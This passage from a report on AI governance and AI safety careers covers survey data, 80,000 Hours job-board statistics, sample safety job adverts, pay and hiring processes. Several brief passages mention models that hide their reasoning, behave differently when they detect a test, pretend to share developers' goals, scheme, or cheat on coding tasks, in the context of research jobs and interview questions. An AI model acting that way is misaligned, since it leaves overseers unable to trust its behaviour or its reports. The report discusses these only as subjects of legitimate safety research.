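The compliance officer needs less information from the same test, but in a fixed form that gives the model's exact version, the date, the score, who ran the test and what the company did about the result. In California, a large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any role outside evaluators played, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). New York's requirements are much the same, and a company can meet them with its system card, the technical document that many developers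 already publish with a new model, if it contains the required information. The same results can therefore go into a research paper, a system card and a regulator's file.

The researcher and the officer may disagree about the next test, though. If the questions have leaked into the model's training data, the researcher will want new ones, but the officer may prefer to keep the old ones so that the new score can be compared with the last. They may also disagree about what to publish, because the laws let a company remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, and other researchers may need those details to repeat the experiment.

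The choice between 38 and 57 matters more than either disagreement. Both scores are genuine, and reporting only 38 would spare the company the stricter safeguards, but 57 is closer to what a determined amateur could get out of the model. An officer with a legal background may not know to ask how many attempts the model had, so the engineers who ran the test should at least read the summary before it goes out. An outside auditor who knows the subject could ask the same question, if the audit covers the tests as well as the paperwork.

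### Who does the work

Most employers give AI governance work to an existing department rather than creating a new one. IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024, and 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. Privacy departments had the main responsibility in 22% of cases, legal and compliance in another 22%, IT in 17% and data governance in 10%.

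Only ten of the survey's 671 respondents said their organisation would need no additional AI governance staff over the next year, and the average need was about ten more people. But only 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. Most employers may have intended to give the work to existing staff. Tight budgets were probably part of the reason, since 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient. Among organisations with budgets above $5 million, 38% were recruiting, compared with 6% of those with less than $100,000.

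In IAPP's case studies, AI compliance work grows out of other jobs. Mastercard's privacy and data strategy teams had worked together for almost five years, starting with Europe's data protection law, before the company combined their AI work into one programme in 2022. IBM adapted its system for privacy assessments and renamed its Chief Privacy Office the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. It also placed compliance specialists in its business units to help assess new AI systems. Randstad, a recruitment company that faces the supermarket's problem in practice, runs AI governance from its joint legal and data protection department. At the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, any employee can join a "Purple Team" that attacks AI tools before release and suggests fixes. Of these examples, the Purple Team's work is the least like filling in forms and the most likely to find something like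 the parental leave penalty.

IAPP recommends that privacy or ethics departments lead AI governance, largely because of how confident survey respondents were about complying with the AI Act. Where privacy was in charge, 67% were confident, compared with 36% where IT was. This is weak support, since respondents can be confident without being compliant. Organisations that put IT in charge also used AI less, so they may have had less reason to prepare. Many respondents were presumably privacy staff judging their own departments, and Credo AI, which co-published the survey, sells AI governance software. The survey is also more than two years old and predates the Omnibus.

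The privacy departments taking on this work may be getting smaller. ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report and found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Different people may have answered each year, so the real fall could be smaller. But a team of five that adds AI assessments to its privacy assessments will be tempted by the same shortcuts the supermarket's officer faced.

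Job adverts also suggest that employers are adding AI to existing posts. Yener and colleagues used a program to sort their 1,143 privacy adverts, 51% of which mentioned AI, into 18 groups by the similarity of their wording. AI appeared in groups about compliance, law and data governance, whereas most of the adverts that mentioned it should have ended up together if AI governance had become a separate job within privacy. The two groups most clearly about AI, one on monitoring models for risk and the other on legal oversight of AI products, together made up less than 6% of the adverts.

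These employers emphasised communication more than programming. Their adverts mentioned communication 1,030 times, while only 96 adverts mentioned the programming language Python. They most often asked for four to six years' experience. IAPP's main privacy certificate appeared 373 times, compared with 16 for its AI governance certificate. The median salary among adverts that gave one was $135,425, which is probably too high for the field as a whole because employers disclose pay more often in expensive cities.

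Some of the groups are questionable. Yener and colleagues labelled one "Data Stewardship", though its typical words included "fiduciary", "estate" and "insurance" and its adverts were more likely for people who manage family trusts. The study's search terms also picked up an advert for a Tobacco Compliance Officer. Such errors affect only a few adverts. A bigger problem is that the study didn't compare privacy jobs with other jobs. Mentions of AI may have become just as common in adverts for accountants, for example.

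The new laws also create jobs at the agencies that enforce them and receive these reports. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A separate office within the state's financial regulator will register developers and collect their incident reports. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), a little over three months before the first 72-hour deadlines could fall.

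## What AI safety job postings ask for

Employers often give AI compliance work to a privacy officer or lawyer who can learn about AI. Organisations that advertise AI safety jobs want other skills. Many of their adverts appear on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, whose staff try to list only jobs that could contribute to a career reducing the largest risks from AI. They would probably leave out most content moderation or privacy jobs, but they include jobs protecting AI companies' computers from intruders, which is a different occupation from machine-learning safety engineering.

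The board grew quickly at first. Staff posted an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (March 2025). Some of that growth may have come from staff getting better at adding jobs. Postings that called for policy skills became more common after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours put AI governance and policy at the top of its career rankings. Governments were setting up AI bodies that year, but staff may also have looked harder for policy jobs because 80,000 Hours had just recommended policy careers.

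Growth then slowed. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations, averaging roughly 83 a month until the end of May 2024 and 115 a month afterwards. Even the later rate is small compared with the wider market. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 331,445 US postings in 2025 for jobs that directly contribute to building AI systems. At 115 a month, the board's worldwide total would be about one posting for every 240 of those.

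### Skills across the whole board

80,000 Hours labels each posting with the few skills that its staff consider most important.

| Skill | Share of all postings | Postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43.0% | 1,571 |
| Policy | 24.4% | 890 |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 758 |
| Operations | 19.2% | 702 |
| Information security | 18.7% | 683 |
| Management | 14.0% | 512 |
| Strategy | 12.2% (since June 2024) | 298 |
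| Outreach | 6.9% | 253 |
| Data | 2.3% | 83 |
| Legal | 1.2% | 44 |
| Finance | 1.2% | 43 |
| Other | 4.8% | 176 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some postings have two or three labels. The operations figure is too high because 80,000 Hours filed strategy jobs under operations until mid-2024, when it gave them a separate label. The true share may be nearer 15%, but that estimate assumes employers wanted strategists and operations staff in the same proportions before and after the change.

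Research is the most common label by a wide margin, but it is broad. It could cover a legal scholar who writes about liability as well as an engineer who trains models, so the 43% doesn't measure demand for alignment researchers. The label appears with policy on 414 postings and with software engineering on 362.

Few postings are for lawyers or accountants, and most of those also involve other kinds of work. Of the 44 legal postings, 27 also have the policy label, 25 have the research label, and 19 have both. Of the 43 finance postings, 27 also have the operations label. A charity with 15 staff might well want one person to keep the accounts, run payroll and negotiate the lease.

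Most postings are for people with some experience. 80,000 Hours found that jobs asking for one to four or five to nine years' experience were the most common on its job board and had grown the most. Entry-level and senior jobs were scarcer. Employers often told the organisation that they would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience, but they may not advertise such jobs.

80,000 Hours also helps fill jobs through private searches. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that its headhunting team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates. Some of those employers may have advertised the same jobs, but 187 is more than half the number of postings the board would carry in three months at its recent rate, so a count of adverts could miss a lot of recruitment.

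### How employers differ

The mix of skills changes a great deal from one type of employer to another.

| Employers | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| Governments and other public bodies | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |
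| Non-profits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |

These four groups contain fewer than half of the 3,654 postings. The AI companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and the universities are organisations with a word such as "university" or "college" in their names. Many employers, particularly small companies, belong to none of the groups, so the table is a better guide to OpenAI than to a small start-up.

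One employer also placed most of the public-sector postings. The UK's AI Security Institute, in London, accounted for 215 of the 386, including 71 of the 91 that called for software engineering. Almost a quarter of all public-sector postings called for software engineering, but at the other public bodies the share was only 11.7%. Anthropic placed 253 of the AI companies' postings, but it distorts their figures much less, because 45.5% of its postings called for information security, close to the group's average.

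AI companies ask for information security more often than any other skill, in 314 of their 645 postings. A security engineer might control who can copy a model's files or check whether an intruder has reached the training data. Career advice about AI safety tends to focus on research, so this demand may surprise people planning to enter the field.

However, a field that makes up almost half of the postings on the board may make up a much smaller share of the jobs at the companies. Suppose a company has 600 openings, ten of them in security, and 80,000 Hours lists those ten and ten others. Security then makes up 50% of the company's postings on the board but less than 2% of its openings. The staff may also list security jobs more readily than other engineering jobs, because almost anyone who secures an AI company's network helps protect its models, while a programmer working on the billing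 page does not.

Security isn't an easy way in for beginners either. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports that 0.7% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries had a junior title and 6.7% had a senior one. Postings with senior titles grew by 65% in the six months to March 2026, while those with junior titles grew by 5.9%. Most postings have neither kind of title, so some may still suit beginners.

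### Which skills appear together

The labels can also help show whether employers want one person with two skills or two different people. Two common skills will often appear in the same posting by chance. Comparing the number of postings that have both labels with the number expected if the skills were unrelated accounts for this.

Software engineering and information security appear together in postings 1.6 times as often as chance would predict. Of the 3,654 postings on the board, 758, or 20.7%, have the software label. If the two skills were unrelated, about 20.7% of the 683 security postings, or 142, would have it too. The actual number is 231, and dividing 231 by 142 gives the ratio of 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean no connection, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the skills tend to appear apart.

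| Postings | Pair of skills | Actual number | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole board | Software engineering and security | 231 | 142 | 1.6 |
| Whole board | Research and software engineering | 362 | 326 | 1.1 |
| Whole board | Research and security | 192 | 294 | 0.65 |
| AI companies | Software engineering and security | 129 | 123 | 1.05 |
| AI companies | Research and software engineering | 111 | 94 | 1.2 |
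| AI companies | Research and security | 52 | 116 | 0.45 |
| Public bodies | Research and policy | 66 | 102 | 0.65 |
| Non-profits | Research and policy | 76 | 61 | 1.25 |

At AI companies, only 52 postings have both the research and security labels, compared with about 116 expected if the two were unrelated. Among the companies' security postings, 17% also call for research, compared with 56% of their other postings. This suggests that the companies have separate tracks for people who study models and people who secure them.

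At universities, by contrast, 32 of the 45 security postings also have the research label, presumably because a university is more likely to want someone to study attacks than to guard a valuable model. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a comparable job in 2026. It asked for knowledge of network security, strong scientific programming and research ability, as shown by publications, technical reports or open-source software.

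Part of the low ratio at AI companies comes from the way 80,000 Hours labels jobs. Its staff use an average of about 1.6 labels per posting, which leaves little room for a second skill, so even unrelated skills will appear together less often than the calculation predicts. But research and software engineering are subject to the same limit at the same companies, and they appear together slightly more often than chance would predict. The shortage of labels therefore can't explain the whole gap between 1.2 and 0.45.

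Mixing different employers can push a ratio the other way. For example, a board might have 100 postings from a think tank, none of them technical, and 100 from an AI company. Half the company's postings call for software skills, half call for security and 25 call for both, the number expected by chance. Across all 200 postings, only 12.5 would be expected to call for both, so the ratio is 2. It is above 1 only because the think tank hires no technical staff, but a reader could conclude that employers want the two skills in one person.

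Something like this may explain the ratio of 1.6 for software engineering and security, since the ratio falls to 1.05 at the AI companies. It is still about 1.6 among all the other postings on the board, but those come from hundreds of organisations as different as ministries and security firms. So the figures give little reason to think that an AI company prefers security staff who are also software engineers. However, the figures may be too coarse to show such a preference, because a labeller might consider programming too obvious a part of a security engineer's job to label separately.

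Non-profits combine research and policy in one posting slightly more often than chance would predict, and public bodies do so much less often. A think tank may expect one person to study a problem and write the recommendations. The AI Security Institute seems to separate the two, since only 27 of its postings have both labels and chance would predict about 46.

The ratios describe jobs, not people, so a low ratio doesn't mean that few people have both skills or that a security engineer couldn't move into research. Someone who has spent years breaking into networks might be very good at finding ways around a model's safeguards. The ratios also don't measure how scarce each skill is, because an employer might receive 500 good applications for one type of job and none for the other.

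### Leadership jobs

The board had 349 postings, from 142 organisations, whose titles included a word such as "chief", "head", "director" or "founder". Of these, 52.4% had the management label, 35.5% operations, 33.8% policy and 27.2% strategy, while 8.6% had the research label, 6% security and 2.9% software engineering. The label most often paired with management was operations, on 73 postings.

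The labels record what stands out about a job, so they don't show that research experience is of little use to a future leader. Almost half of these postings lack even the management label, though directors need to manage. An employer seeking a director for a research institute might stress fundraising and management because everyone who applies will know the research.

A leadership job can depend on technical judgement. OpenAI sought a Head of Preparedness, at a base salary of $555,000 plus shares, who would be responsible for carrying out its framework for handling catastrophic risks, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000*. Whoever holds the post has to understand the test results well enough to challenge the people who produced them. Employers may be especially likely to fill such jobs privately, in which case the 349 adverts would be little guide to how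 organisations choose their most senior people.

### Safety among all the jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours selects a small part of the jobs that AI companies advertise. Denain and Hutcheson looked at all the companies' openings in early March 2026 and found that go-to-market work (sales and related jobs) was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its share had risen over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

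Many of the new sales jobs are technical. For example, an engineer who helps a bank fit a chatbot into its customer service counts as go-to-market staff. Jobs helping customers adopt AI grew from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. A software engineer who wants to join an AI company may therefore find more openings helping customers than doing research.

Denain and Hutcheson don't give a separate share for safety. Their research category presumably includes people who make models more capable as well as people who study whether those models are safe, and safeguards engineers may be in another category. They give no earlier figure for research, so it isn't clear whether its share has changed. At OpenAI, 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of the total, which implies about 700 openings, with about 50 in research.

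These shares depend on how jobs are classified. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used an AI coding agent to classify openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and put go-to-market work at about 40% for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two counts were done at different times, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in openings. At Google DeepMind, the article found 36% of openings in research and only 6% in go-to-market work, in large part because Google's existing sales staff sell DeepMind's models.

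The article's categories are particularly unhelpful for tracking safety jobs. It counts alignment and interpretability as research, and groups AI safety with trust and safety and ordinary security engineering. A company could therefore double its alignment team without adding anyone to the safety category, or hire ten network security engineers and appear to have become more concerned about AI risk.

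Job postings from a single point in time can also mislead. The article found only seven research openings across OpenAI's ten research teams, and none in alignment. It favoured the explanation that OpenAI had moved on from research to products over the possibility that the teams were full or hiring privately. Yet by May 2026 the company was advertising for someone to study the safety of AI systems that improve themselves, and by September for researchers to make its AI agents safer.

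### What individual adverts require

Ten job adverts from 2026 show some of the detail that applicants most need and that labels and percentages leave out, such as whether "research" means five years of software development or a published paper. They illustrate how requirements vary between employers, but they are not a representative sample, and a different ten could give a different impression.

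Employers use different terms for essential requirements. Google DeepMind separates "minimum" from "preferred" qualifications. The minimum qualifications in its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) are a degree in computing or equivalent experience, three years in software or machine learning, and experience working with research teams. Research on the safety and alignment of frontier systems is preferred but not required.

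Anthropic is less strict in its wording but expects more knowledge of the subject. In its advert for alignment science, it tells applicants that they "may be a good fit" if they have significant engineering experience, some experience of AI research projects and some familiarity with technical safety research. It adds that they don't need every skill or any formal credentials, but further down it requires a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. These statements are compatible if experience can replace the degree, but an applicant who read only the first half of the advert could miss the requirement.

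OpenAI asks for the least background in safety. Its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role is on a team that trains AI agents to avoid harmful actions and turns real incidents into new tests. Applicants "don't need prior safety or alignment experience", and the company welcomes people who have only recently realised that the subject matters. But they must have shown strength in research engineering, machine-learning engineering or a similar field, and be able to run a vaguely defined project from start to finish.

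*Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is for a team that studies how models might hide their reasoning or behave differently when they detect a test. Applicants can have expertise in technical AI safety or broader experience of research on frontier language models. The institute lists familiarity with the alignment literature as "useful signal" but doesn't expect every research scientist to have it.

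The table compares these four adverts with four others. One is Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), for a senior researcher to work on the safety of the company's Gemini models after their initial training. The other three are for a safety analytics engineer at OpenAI and two jobs at the non-profit METR.

| Employer and job | Main skills | Degree | Experience | Yearly pay | Knowledge of AI safety or alignment |
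|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | Engineering, machine-learning experiments | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | "Significant" | $350,000–500,000 plus shares | Some familiarity expected |
| OpenAI, agent safety | Research or machine-learning engineering | None stated | No set number of years | $380,000–500,000 plus shares | Not needed |
| OpenAI, safety analytics | SQL, dashboards, communication | None stated | 5 years | $210,000–260,000 plus shares | Not listed; trust and safety experience welcome |
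| Google DeepMind, safety and alignment engineer | Software or machine learning, work with researchers | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | 3 years | $174,000–253,000 plus shares (US) | Preferred |
| Google DeepMind, senior safety scientist | Machine learning, language models | PhD or equivalent experience | 6 years and a publication | $262,000–365,000 plus shares | Preferred |
| UK AISI, model transparency | Language-model research or engineering, use of AI agents | None stated | Open; visible record of good work | £85,000–95,000 for most hires | Required unless the applicant has frontier-model experience |
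| METR, technical staff | Research execution, software engineering | None stated | No set number of years | $285,548–503,116 | Not listed |
| METR, cloud infrastructure | Cloud systems, Python | None stated | 8 years | $285,548–428,581 | Welcome |

None of the eight postings strictly requires a degree. Five don't mention one, and the other three accept equivalent experience. Google DeepMind's advert for the senior scientist requires at least one publication at a machine-learning conference or in a journal, which is hard to get outside a university or research laboratory. In the version posted on 10 June, DeepMind (2026) also prefers candidates with five years' work on safety and alignment, including a record of reducing models' risks at scale, which few people outside large AI companies could have acquired.

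Experience is often the bigger obstacle. The last two of the ten adverts are also for research engineers at Google DeepMind. *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) requires five years of software development, including three of testing, maintaining or launching products. *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind* (2026) requires eight years in machine learning or large software systems. DeepMind therefore uses the same job title for safety jobs that require three, five and eight years of experience.

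Someone who has spent six years building recommendation software alongside a research team, but has never read a paper on alignment, meets the experience requirements for DeepMind's safety and alignment job and probably for its mitigations job. Someone who finished university a year ago and has since published two good alignment experiments doesn't meet the experience requirements for either. But at Anthropic or the AI Security Institute, the recent graduate may be the stronger candidate, because both value experience with language models and the institute asks for a visible record of relevant work. Meeting the written minimums only makes someone eligible, though. If 300 applicants meet them, a manager may well use the "preferred" list to choose among them.

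The AI Security Institute also requires all its researchers and engineers to be able to build and supervise AI agents while checking the quality of their work. Few job adverts would have mentioned this skill three years ago. OpenAI similarly wants its safety analyst to have used or built data tools that rely on agents.

### Pay and other conditions

American salaries for these jobs are high, but the ranges are hard to compare. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind add shares, which could be worth more than the salary or very little. METR offers no shares, and it promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. Its range for technical staff overlaps almost completely with Anthropic's and OpenAI's ranges for safety researchers. Google DeepMind's figures look much lower, but they exclude any shares. The figure for its safety and alignment engineer comes from its US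 advert for the job, not the London one.

METR may pay security specialists even more than researchers. Its August 2026 posting for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offers $328,000 to $579,000, higher at both ends than its June range for technical staff. METR might have raised all its salaries that summer, or security engineers may be hard to find. METR needs strong security because it tests other companies' unreleased models, and those companies have to trust it with their secrets.

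British public salaries are far lower and have an unusual structure. The AI Security Institute expects to make most of its appointments to the model transparency team at a level with a base salary of £44,195, which a "technical allowance" roughly doubles. The government also pays almost 29% of the base salary, about £12,800 a year, into a pension. Without the allowance, the pay would be close to the £45,505 to £51,241 that the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026) offered in London. An engineer with the right skills could therefore earn almost twice as much at the AI Security Institute as at another public-interest employer in the same city.

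Employers sometimes pay well for work that is still uncertain. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on self-improving systems. Its posting, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, places the job in the Preparedness team. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* lists duties such as defending models against corrupted training data and tracking how much of OpenAI's own engineering its systems have automated. OpenAI's posting also asks for reasoning about "problems that might exist in the future, but might not exist now". Early alignment researchers did similar work, usually for less pay.

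Some of the firmest requirements concern location and security checks rather than skill. METR wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both ask for three days. The institute may be able to hire technical staff of any nationality, but everyone needs a criminal record check, and for its transparency team it strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. The institute says that check usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, so a researcher who has just moved there could be at a disadvantage despite meeting every technical requirement. The highest level of clearance usually requires ten years' residence.

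## How employers choose among applicants

One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a study of people moving into the field from other careers. Reviewing them all would take about 56 hours at five minutes each, or less than six hours at the 30 seconds each that one interviewee described.

Employers therefore narrow the field in stages, spending more time per person at each successive stage. Several publish an outline of their process, including OpenAI (*Interview guide*), UK AISI (*Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*) and METR (*Careers*). Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, do the same in *Careers at Apollo* and *Our Hiring Process*. The most candid account is Farquhar and Shah (2026), *We're hiring! (July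 2026)*, for the Google DeepMind safety team that Shah leads.

| Employer | First screen | Test | Main interviews | Final checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Résumé, then a call | One or more, such as paired coding or a take-home project | 4–6 hours with 4–6 people | Possibly references |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety | CV and note, then a short interview | Coding during interviews | About four | Interviews to match people with teams |
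| Apollo Research | CV and short questions, then a 30-minute call | Take-home task of 2–2.5 hours | Usually three, an hour each | Interview with leadership |
| METR | Coding test | Paid take-home work | Technical and behavioural | Paid trial in person, about two days |
| UK AISI, technical jobs | CV and short statement | One or two | Two to four, including one with leadership | Security checks |
| Epoch AI | Application, partly anonymous | Coding interview; paid task of 5–10 hours | Technical interview, then the manager | Not listed |

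### The application form

Farquhar and Shah ask for two paragraphs with the CV, one on why the applicant would suit the team and one on why the applicant wants to join it. They ask for "simple blunt language" and promise that a person will read both paragraphs. The second paragraph matters most for someone changing careers, because a CV without safety work can't show whether the applicant takes extreme risks from AI seriously.

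A thoughtful application letter used to be a good sign partly because it took effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs. Before AI writing tools became common, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers were right to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. After AI tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted success.

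Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. Safety employers should be less affected, because they test and interview people before hiring them. But they can test only those who get past the first screen, and that screen is getting harder to run. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that recruiters had seen CVs that matched the advert too closely to be believable. One recruiter had phoned applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed.

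Employers mostly allow AI help with applications, within limits. Under the rules in Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), applicants write the first draft themselves and may then use Claude to improve it. UK AISI's September 2026 advert, *Misuse Red Team*, permits AI help if every example is true and comes from the applicant's own experience.

CV screening was already unreliable. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo Research, advised applicants to read a rejection without an interview as "You clearly aren't there yet". A mentor on the MATS fellowship disagreed in the comments. The mentor had screened many CVs and thought the process was very noisy, but had learned far more from a ten-hour work task. Many of the people the mentor accepted had CVs that looked mediocre.

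### Tests, interviews and trials

AI has also caused problems for hiring tests. Tristan Hume designed a test for engineers applying to Anthropic to make models run faster, which is not a safety job. Applicants had four hours to speed up a program on an imaginary chip, and more than 1,000 people have taken some version of the test. It helped Anthropic hire several people straight from their undergraduate degrees who became some of the team's best engineers.

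Hume recounts in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) that Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every applicant. Hume made the problem harder and cut the time to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within that limit. Applicants would have done best by leaving the whole problem to Claude. Hume didn't want to ban AI, because engineers use it at work, so Hume wrote puzzles that use a tiny, deliberately unusual instruction set that Claude was unlikely to have seen. Early scores agreed well with the quality of applicants' past work. However, the puzzles no longer resemble the job, and Anthropic has released stronger models since Hume described the puzzles in January 2026.

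Whether applicants may use AI depends on the team as well as the company. Anthropic forbids AI in take-home tests and live interviews unless the company says otherwise, and Google DeepMind's general guide gives the same rule. But Farquhar and Shah, who hire for a team at Google DeepMind, allow coding agents in all their engineering interviews and expect most applicants who don't use them to fail.

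Interviews about safety research vary even more, as Yong and Joseph explain in *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*. Yong is a machine-learning researcher, and Joseph manages research programmes at Constellation, a non-profit that runs fellowships. Interviewers often set an open problem, such as how to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. A weak candidate recites the right concepts, while a stronger one might ask whether the team can read the model's reasoning, then suggest giving the model the same task twice, once with signs that someone is watching and once without. The candidate might add that the signs could make the task harder, which would spoil the comparison.

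Interviewers also test "research taste", the ability to pick problems worth working on, and ask what the candidate would change about a past project. They watch whether the candidate concedes to good objections but not to bad ones. Hobbhahn had conducted about 70 to 100 interviews by late 2023 and thought it very hard to fake being a good machine-learning engineer for an hour.

A work trial can reveal things that an interview misses. One organisation in *New talent is coming to AI safety* found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trials, while a candidate with a less obviously suitable background did very well by setting priorities, working thoroughly and using independent judgement. Some organisations told MATS they would like four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship, though participants would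 produce less research. But in-person trials are difficult for people who need a visa or can't take time off from another job.

Hiring can be slow. Google DeepMind says its process takes four to ten weeks, and Farquhar and Shah say theirs usually takes at least a couple of months. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. A personal connection can help before the process begins. Google DeepMind's employees can refer people they know, but only if they can vouch for the person's work.

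### What hiring managers say they want

MATS has twice asked employers what kind of people they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff held 31 interviews of 30 minutes to two hours with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Carson Jones and colleagues reported the interviewees' general view without naming them or counting how many held it, and sorted researchers into three types.

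| Type | Main strength | Who wanted them in 2024 | How employers recognised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next | Safety teams at frontier AI companies; small technical organisations | Number of papers or code contributions; speed in coding tests |
| Connector | Develops new ideas that link theory to experiments | Few employers; universities more than most | Weeks of conversation with several experts |
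| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates well | Organisations with 10–30 staff | Management experience |

Low demand for Connectors doesn't mean the field had enough of them. Many small organisations exist to pursue one founder's idea, so they have little use for a second person with a different idea. A reader compared asking organisations about their demand for Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager. In reply, one of the report's contributors estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators.

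The ranking has also dated. In the late 2025 interviews, employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. The old ways of recognising an Iterator have also become less useful, because the number of code contributions now depends partly on how much someone uses an AI agent.

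In its 2025 interviews, MATS Research found that employers gave the most weight to having worked directly with a candidate or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. MATS calls such an endorsement a "calibrated reference", because the employer knows the referee's standards well enough to interpret the praise. Ordinary academic references count for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

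MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and one person conducted all 23 interviews and wrote the report. Fewer of the interviews covered governance jobs, so the finding is weaker for those jobs. MATS also stands to benefit from the finding, because it offers fellowships under well-known mentors, which are one way to get a calibrated reference.

Respondents to two other surveys emphasised what applicants can do without connections. In 2025, 38 people running organisations that work on making AGI go well answered a survey by 80,000 Hours. According to its *Survey results*, they strongly advised applicants to publish projects, blog posts and things they had built with AI, because employers can then judge both ability and initiative. Several thought a short course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background in AI for most jobs, though not for technical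 research. Respondents had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI.

BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI risk, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. BlueDot reported that these employers mainly lacked people who could lead work independently and "hit the ground running". Candidates could have built their track record in another field, but they should be able to explain in their own words why AI risk matters. The employers had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the pay at large technology companies, so they wanted people with reasons other than money for taking the job.

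BlueDot says that employers regard its free, 30-hour course as "a strong signal of motivation". The 38 leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey put BlueDot's courses first among ways to learn, but 80,000 Hours also promotes training and doesn't say how many leaders named each programme. A free course becomes a weaker signal as more applicants complete it.

MATS, 80,000 Hours and BlueDot did not check who was hired. A leader could sincerely recommend blogging and then hire a former colleague. The advice to publish is also compatible with a preference for references, since a blog post may get someone an interview and an employer may use references to choose between the last two candidates.

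### What a portfolio shows

Hobbhahn compares two imaginary applicants for an interpretability job. They have similar backgrounds in machine learning and equally interesting ideas, but one has also finished a three-month project and published the code. The employer can judge that person's skill directly, and can see that they finish what they start and probably enjoy the work. The project took far less time than five years of university, but the employer learns much more from it about how the two would do the job.

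Different kinds of work in a portfolio can show an employer different things. A replication repeats a published experiment, so the employer can compare the applicant's result with the original. If a paper reports that a model cheats on 30% of coding tasks and the applicant gets 12%, tracing the difference to one sentence in the instructions would show more skill than getting 30% again. Evaluation code shows whether other people can run the applicant's work, especially if the maintainers of a shared tool have reviewed and accepted it. A published paper has usually satisfied expert reviewers, but if it has eight authors, an employer may not know who did what. A blog post can show how someone reasons about an unsettled question.

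Employers differ in the kinds of work they value from applicants. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé, and says that about half the company's technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning. Apollo Research wants "authorship that speaks louder than credentials", such as finished code, and also values evaluations and red-teaming done outside universities. The AI Security Institute's red team gives more weight to academic success. It looks for papers at leading conferences, well-documented research code and experience with tools such as Inspect, the institute's own evaluation program. None of these employers mentions replications by name, so an applicant who has done one might do best to present it as independent research with its own finding.

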